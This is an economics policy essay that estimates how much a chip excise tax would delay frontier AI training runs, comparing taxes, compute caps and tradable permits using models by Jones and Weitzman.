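If developers kept to their budgets and chip sellers passed on the whole tax, a 10 percent excise would delay the largest AI training runs by about eight days, and a 100 percent excise by a little over two months. Whether these delays are too short or too long depends mainly on how dangerous the most capable models are, which nobody has reliably estimated.

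### Pricing a harm nobody has measured

If an accelerator did $2,000 of harm to other people over its working life, a corrective tax of $2,000 would stop companies from buying chips that were worth less to them than the price plus the harm. Economists can use past data to estimate some harms, such as the effect of data centers on their neighbors' electricity bills. But Faivre and Cen also list catastrophic risk among AI's harms, for which there is no past data.

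An invented example shows the difficulty. At $35,000 each, the $281 billion tax base estimated earlier represents about 8 million accelerators a year. Economists often value a life at about $10 million, which puts the total for 340 million Americans at $3.4 quadrillion.

| Added chance that one year's chips lead to the death of every American | Expected harm | Corrective tax per chip |
|---|---|---|
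| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | $425 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $42,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $4.25 million |

The first tax is about 1 percent of the chip's price, and the last would end the market for the chip. AI researchers' opinions about the risk vary at least as widely as these two taxes.

The harm also depends on how each chip is used. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used about half of its share for research and training and the rest to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the other four divided their computing similarly, less than a quarter of the world's AI computing went into developing frontier models. A uniform tax would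 therefore be too low on the chips used for that development and too high on chips used for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) considers how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but might kill everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. A 2 percent risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent, so society should stop using advanced AI immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

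Even at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should stop using AI eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The best time to stop depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

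In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI delivers if humanity survives | Risk aversion of 1.01 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

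Longer lives matter more than infinite wealth when risk aversion is 2 or 3, because well-being from consumption has a limit. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

The model covers only the choice between using AI and not using it, so it provides no case for a moderate tax. A tax that only delays AI makes sense if the risk falls during the delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model and finds that a pause is best under some assumptions.

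### Deriving the delay

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for a training run, and accelerators make up a share s of the cost. A tax at rate t, fully passed on, multiplies the cost of computing by 1 + ts, so the same budget buys 1 ÷ (1 + ts) as much. If training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) grows by a factor of g each year, the developer catches up after d years, where

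gᵈ = 1 + ts

and therefore

d = ln(1 + ts) ÷ ln(g)

If t is 100 percent, s is 0.5 and g is 4, the delay is 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts g at 5 for frontier language models, and accelerators make up about 37 percent of the non-staff cost of the training run in the earlier example. Using either figure shortens the delay. In the last column, buyers bear only 28 percent of the tax, as they might during a chip shortage.

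| Tax | s = 0.5, g = 4 | s = 0.37, g = 5 | Same, buyers bear 28 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| 25 percent | 31 days | 20 days | 6 days |
| 100 percent | 107 days | 71 days | 22 days |

The 22-day figure is doubtful, because sellers would have to accept $9,800 for a $35,000 chip.

If sellers passed the full tax on to buyers, delaying progress by one year would require a tax of about 1,080 percent, or $378,000 on a $35,000 chip. A constant tax would delay progress only once, because training compute would start from a lower level but still grow fivefold a year. To reduce that growth to fourfold, the government would have to raise the tax to 68 percent after one year, 152 percent after two and 258 percent after three.

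Developers may not keep to a fixed budget. If they buy e percent less computing when its cost rises by 1 percent, the delay becomes

d = e × ln(1 + ts) ÷ ln(g)

A fixed budget means e is 1. If developers pay whatever their plans require, e is zero and the tax delays nothing. If investors lose confidence and cut budgets, e is above 1 and the delay is longer than in the table.

Recent spending suggests that e is below 1 for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, a developer could absorb a 10 percent tax by bringing its budget forward by 11 days, or a 100 percent tax by bringing it forward by three months.

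Lenders seem willing to help AI developers cover the cost of a chip tax. Hutcheson describes $34.5 billion of debt for TPU systems that Anthropic will lease. The largest part pays 5.75 percent interest and has Broadcom's backing, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without that backing, at 8.5 percent. If accelerators are half the cost of these systems, a 10 percent tax would add about $1.7 billion to the debt and about $100 million to annual interest at the lower rate. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

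Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, roughly as much as an 80 percent chip tax would add if it were fully passed on to renters. Epoch AI still considered it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their computing power that year. But the two companies' own demand probably caused much of the price increase, so their expected growth doesn't prove that a tax would have no effect.

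### Better algorithms and automated research

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a twofold to sixfold efficiency improvement per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold by weighting some capability levels more than others.

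If these improvements would continue at the same pace regardless of the tax, the delay in capabilities is shorter than the delay in computing. With an efficiency gain of a per year, the formula becomes

d = ln(1 + ts) ÷ ln(g × a)

At a tenfold gain, a 100 percent tax delays capabilities by 29 days instead of 71, and a 10 percent tax delays them by about 3 days.

But much of the efficiency gain may depend on computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times as many operations. If efficiency gains come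 entirely from larger runs, the tax slows them along with the growth in computing, and the delay is again 71 days.

The evidence for this is suggestive, because the results extrapolate from experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Separate research described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data. An early example, DistilBERT, learned from the outputs of a larger model and kept 97 percent of its capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A chip tax would do less to slow improvements like that.

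Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then do research faster. The loop would keep accelerating only if extra research effort produced a more than proportional gain in software, and estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If all AI progress became twice as fast, the same tax would delay a given capability by half as many days.

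Automated research also makes developers more dependent on chips. A developer that replaces researchers with AI agents spends a larger share of its budget on computing, so a chip tax raises its total costs by more. But the tax would have little effect if AI systems could keep improving their own software without more chips.

### Other uses and other countries

A developer can protect its research from a chip tax by using less computing to serve customers. With a fixed budget, a 10 percent tax reduces the developer's total computing by 3.6 percent. If it uses half of its chips to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could absorb the whole reduction by cutting computing for customers by 7 percent. A 100 percent tax would require cutting computing for customers by 54 percent, which would cost the developer a lot of revenue.

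Developers might prefer to cut research rather than computing for customers, which is becoming more valuable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only threefold to fourfold. Even if a developer cut research, it could cancel experiments and keep its largest training run on schedule, since final runs use only a small part of research computing.

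A chip tax might first reduce purchases by companies outside frontier AI. If the tax made a video company cancel an order during a shortage, OpenAI could buy those chips. The total number of chips in use is therefore a poor measure of how much a tax slows frontier development.

Chips that companies bought before the tax would soften its effect at first, and the tax would not apply to computing abroad. A 100 percent tax would add about 34 percent to the cost of an American data center, which would give companies a strong reason to build in Canada or the Gulf instead. Developers in China would not owe the tax on chips they installed there. If the tax delayed American laboratories by 71 days and did not delay Chinese ones, the American lead would shrink by the same amount.

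### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A government could instead limit the number of chips and let the price adjust. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared the two approaches. If the government knew exactly how companies would respond, it could get the same result with either. In practice, it doesn't know how much companies would lose by doing without chips. A tax fixes the extra amount they pay per chip but leaves the number of chips uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

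Let H be how steeply the harm from one more chip rises as the number of chips grows, and C how steeply the loss from giving up one more chip rises as companies give up more. If σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of that loss, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ² × (C − H) ÷ (2 × C²)

Suppose σ is $4,000 per chip and C is $2,000 for each additional million chips that companies give up. Under a tax, sales would typically miss the government's target by 2 million chips. If the harm per chip rises by only $500 for each additional million chips, those misses do little damage and the tax is better than the limit by $3 billion. If it rises by $8,000, the limit is better by $12 billion.

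Higher electricity bills fit the first case because the harm rises fairly steadily as data centers grow. Extinction risk could fit the second if models become dangerous beyond a certain level of capability. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. It is better to order that number than to offer airlines a price, which might bring too few planes and lead to disaster.

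Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favor a tax or a limit unless it is connected to uncertainty about the companies' losses. For frontier AI it probably is, which favors a limit. A breakthrough could make large training runs both more profitable and more dangerous, and developers would then buy more chips despite the tax, just when restraint mattered most. Jones similarly observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could greatly raise living standards.

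A tax works better when the cost of cutting back varies across many companies, because those that can do so most cheaply cut back first. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they use similar methods, so this advantage is small for a policy aimed at them. It is larger for a tax on everyone who uses accelerators.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the comparison between taxes and quantity limits to several governments acting separately. If their uncertainties are unrelated, each government should apply the original rule for choosing between the two to its own costs and benefits. That result may not hold for AI, where uncertainty is probably shared because a breakthrough in one country soon spreads to others.

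### Caps and tradable permits

A government could limit chip sales or the computing used to train any one model.

| Policy | What the government sets | Effect on a rich developer's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent excise | The tax on each chip | About 8 days' delay, or none if it spends more |
| Limit on chip sales | The number of chips | Little, if it outbids other buyers |
| Tradable permits | The number of permits | Little, if it buys enough permits |
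| Limit on training compute | The size of the run | Blocks any run above the limit |

A limit on training compute is the most direct option and doesn't affect most chip buyers. But the government would have to check what data centers were doing as well as count chips, and it would have to keep lowering the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that better algorithms will let developers train dangerous models with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years to block the same capability. If it improves tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10²⁴. Eventually a single consumer GPU might be enough to train a dangerous model, and then neither a limit nor a chip tax would help much.

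With tradable permits, also called cap-and-trade, the government issues a fixed number of chip permits that companies can buy and sell. The government can raise money by auctioning the permits, and they go to whoever values them most. This is efficient if every chip does the same harm, but frontier laboratories could buy permits from everyone else and keep growing. To slow those laboratories, the government would need separate permits for large training runs.

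In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a system with different goals, namely cutting emissions and helping smaller companies compete. Each large AI company would receive free allowances every year, based on how much computing it does, a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor. Efficient companies could sell their spare allowances or save them for later. The system would cover inference but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting development would damage research.

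In their model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing. If each operation costs a and an allowance for it costs b, the company uses

(k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

operations, where k measures how quickly performance improves with more computing. Without the system, b is zero. If k is 1 and the allowance doubles the cost per operation, the company uses 29 percent less computing. A tax of b per operation would have the same effect.

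The model takes the allowance price as given, so it doesn't show how much a particular cap would reduce computing. The cap is also loose, because a company that does more computing receives more allowances. Only inference needs allowances, so a developer could move chips from serving customers to training, and the proposal could speed up frontier development even though it might save energy.

Letting developers save permits would cause another problem for a safety policy, because a developer could collect several years' worth for one enormous training run. More generally, Weitzman finds in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity works better than permits that companies can save or borrow, in a simple model where companies learn about future costs before regulators do.

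### The case for an adjustable brake

The best argument for a tax is that the government can start with a low rate and change it. The government would learn how buyers respond before it needed a higher rate, and it wouldn't have to decide which models are dangerous. Weitzman points out that the choice between setting a price and limiting the quantity hardly matters if the government can keep adjusting and companies respond immediately. The tax would also create records of who imports chips, which officials could use to enforce a stricter limit later.

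Adjusting the rate would be difficult because companies could stockpile chips before an increase. By the stockpiling formula given earlier, a company that expected the tax to rise from 10 to 100 percent could profit from buying chips up to 15 months ahead. Announcing a higher rate to slow AI development would therefore speed up chip purchases at first. An agency that could raise the rate overnight could prevent some of this stockpiling, but Congress may not want to delegate so large a tax increase.

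Supporters of binding limits object that a rich developer can simply pay the tax. Even $350 million in tax on 100,000 accelerators is small compared with what a leading model can earn. If a training run has a real chance of killing everyone, the government should forbid it, whatever the developer is willing to pay. This objection is convincing for any run that dangerous. A chip tax couldn't replace a ban on such runs, though it could help pay for enforcing one.

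People who oppose any slowing worry about economic growth and national security. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that federal regulation reduced American growth by about 0.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2012, and the White House's position that AI companies need freedom from "bureaucratic red tape" to keep the country's lead. An eight-day delay would have much smaller effects than the regulations in that estimate. With a 100 percent tax, losing the American lead would be a more serious concern.

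Opponents can also argue that delay would lead to more deaths. In Jones's optimistic case, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. For a world of 8 billion people, that would save 40 million lives a year, so an eight-day delay would result in almost 900,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9,000 to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If AI saved fewer than 40 million lives a year, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.
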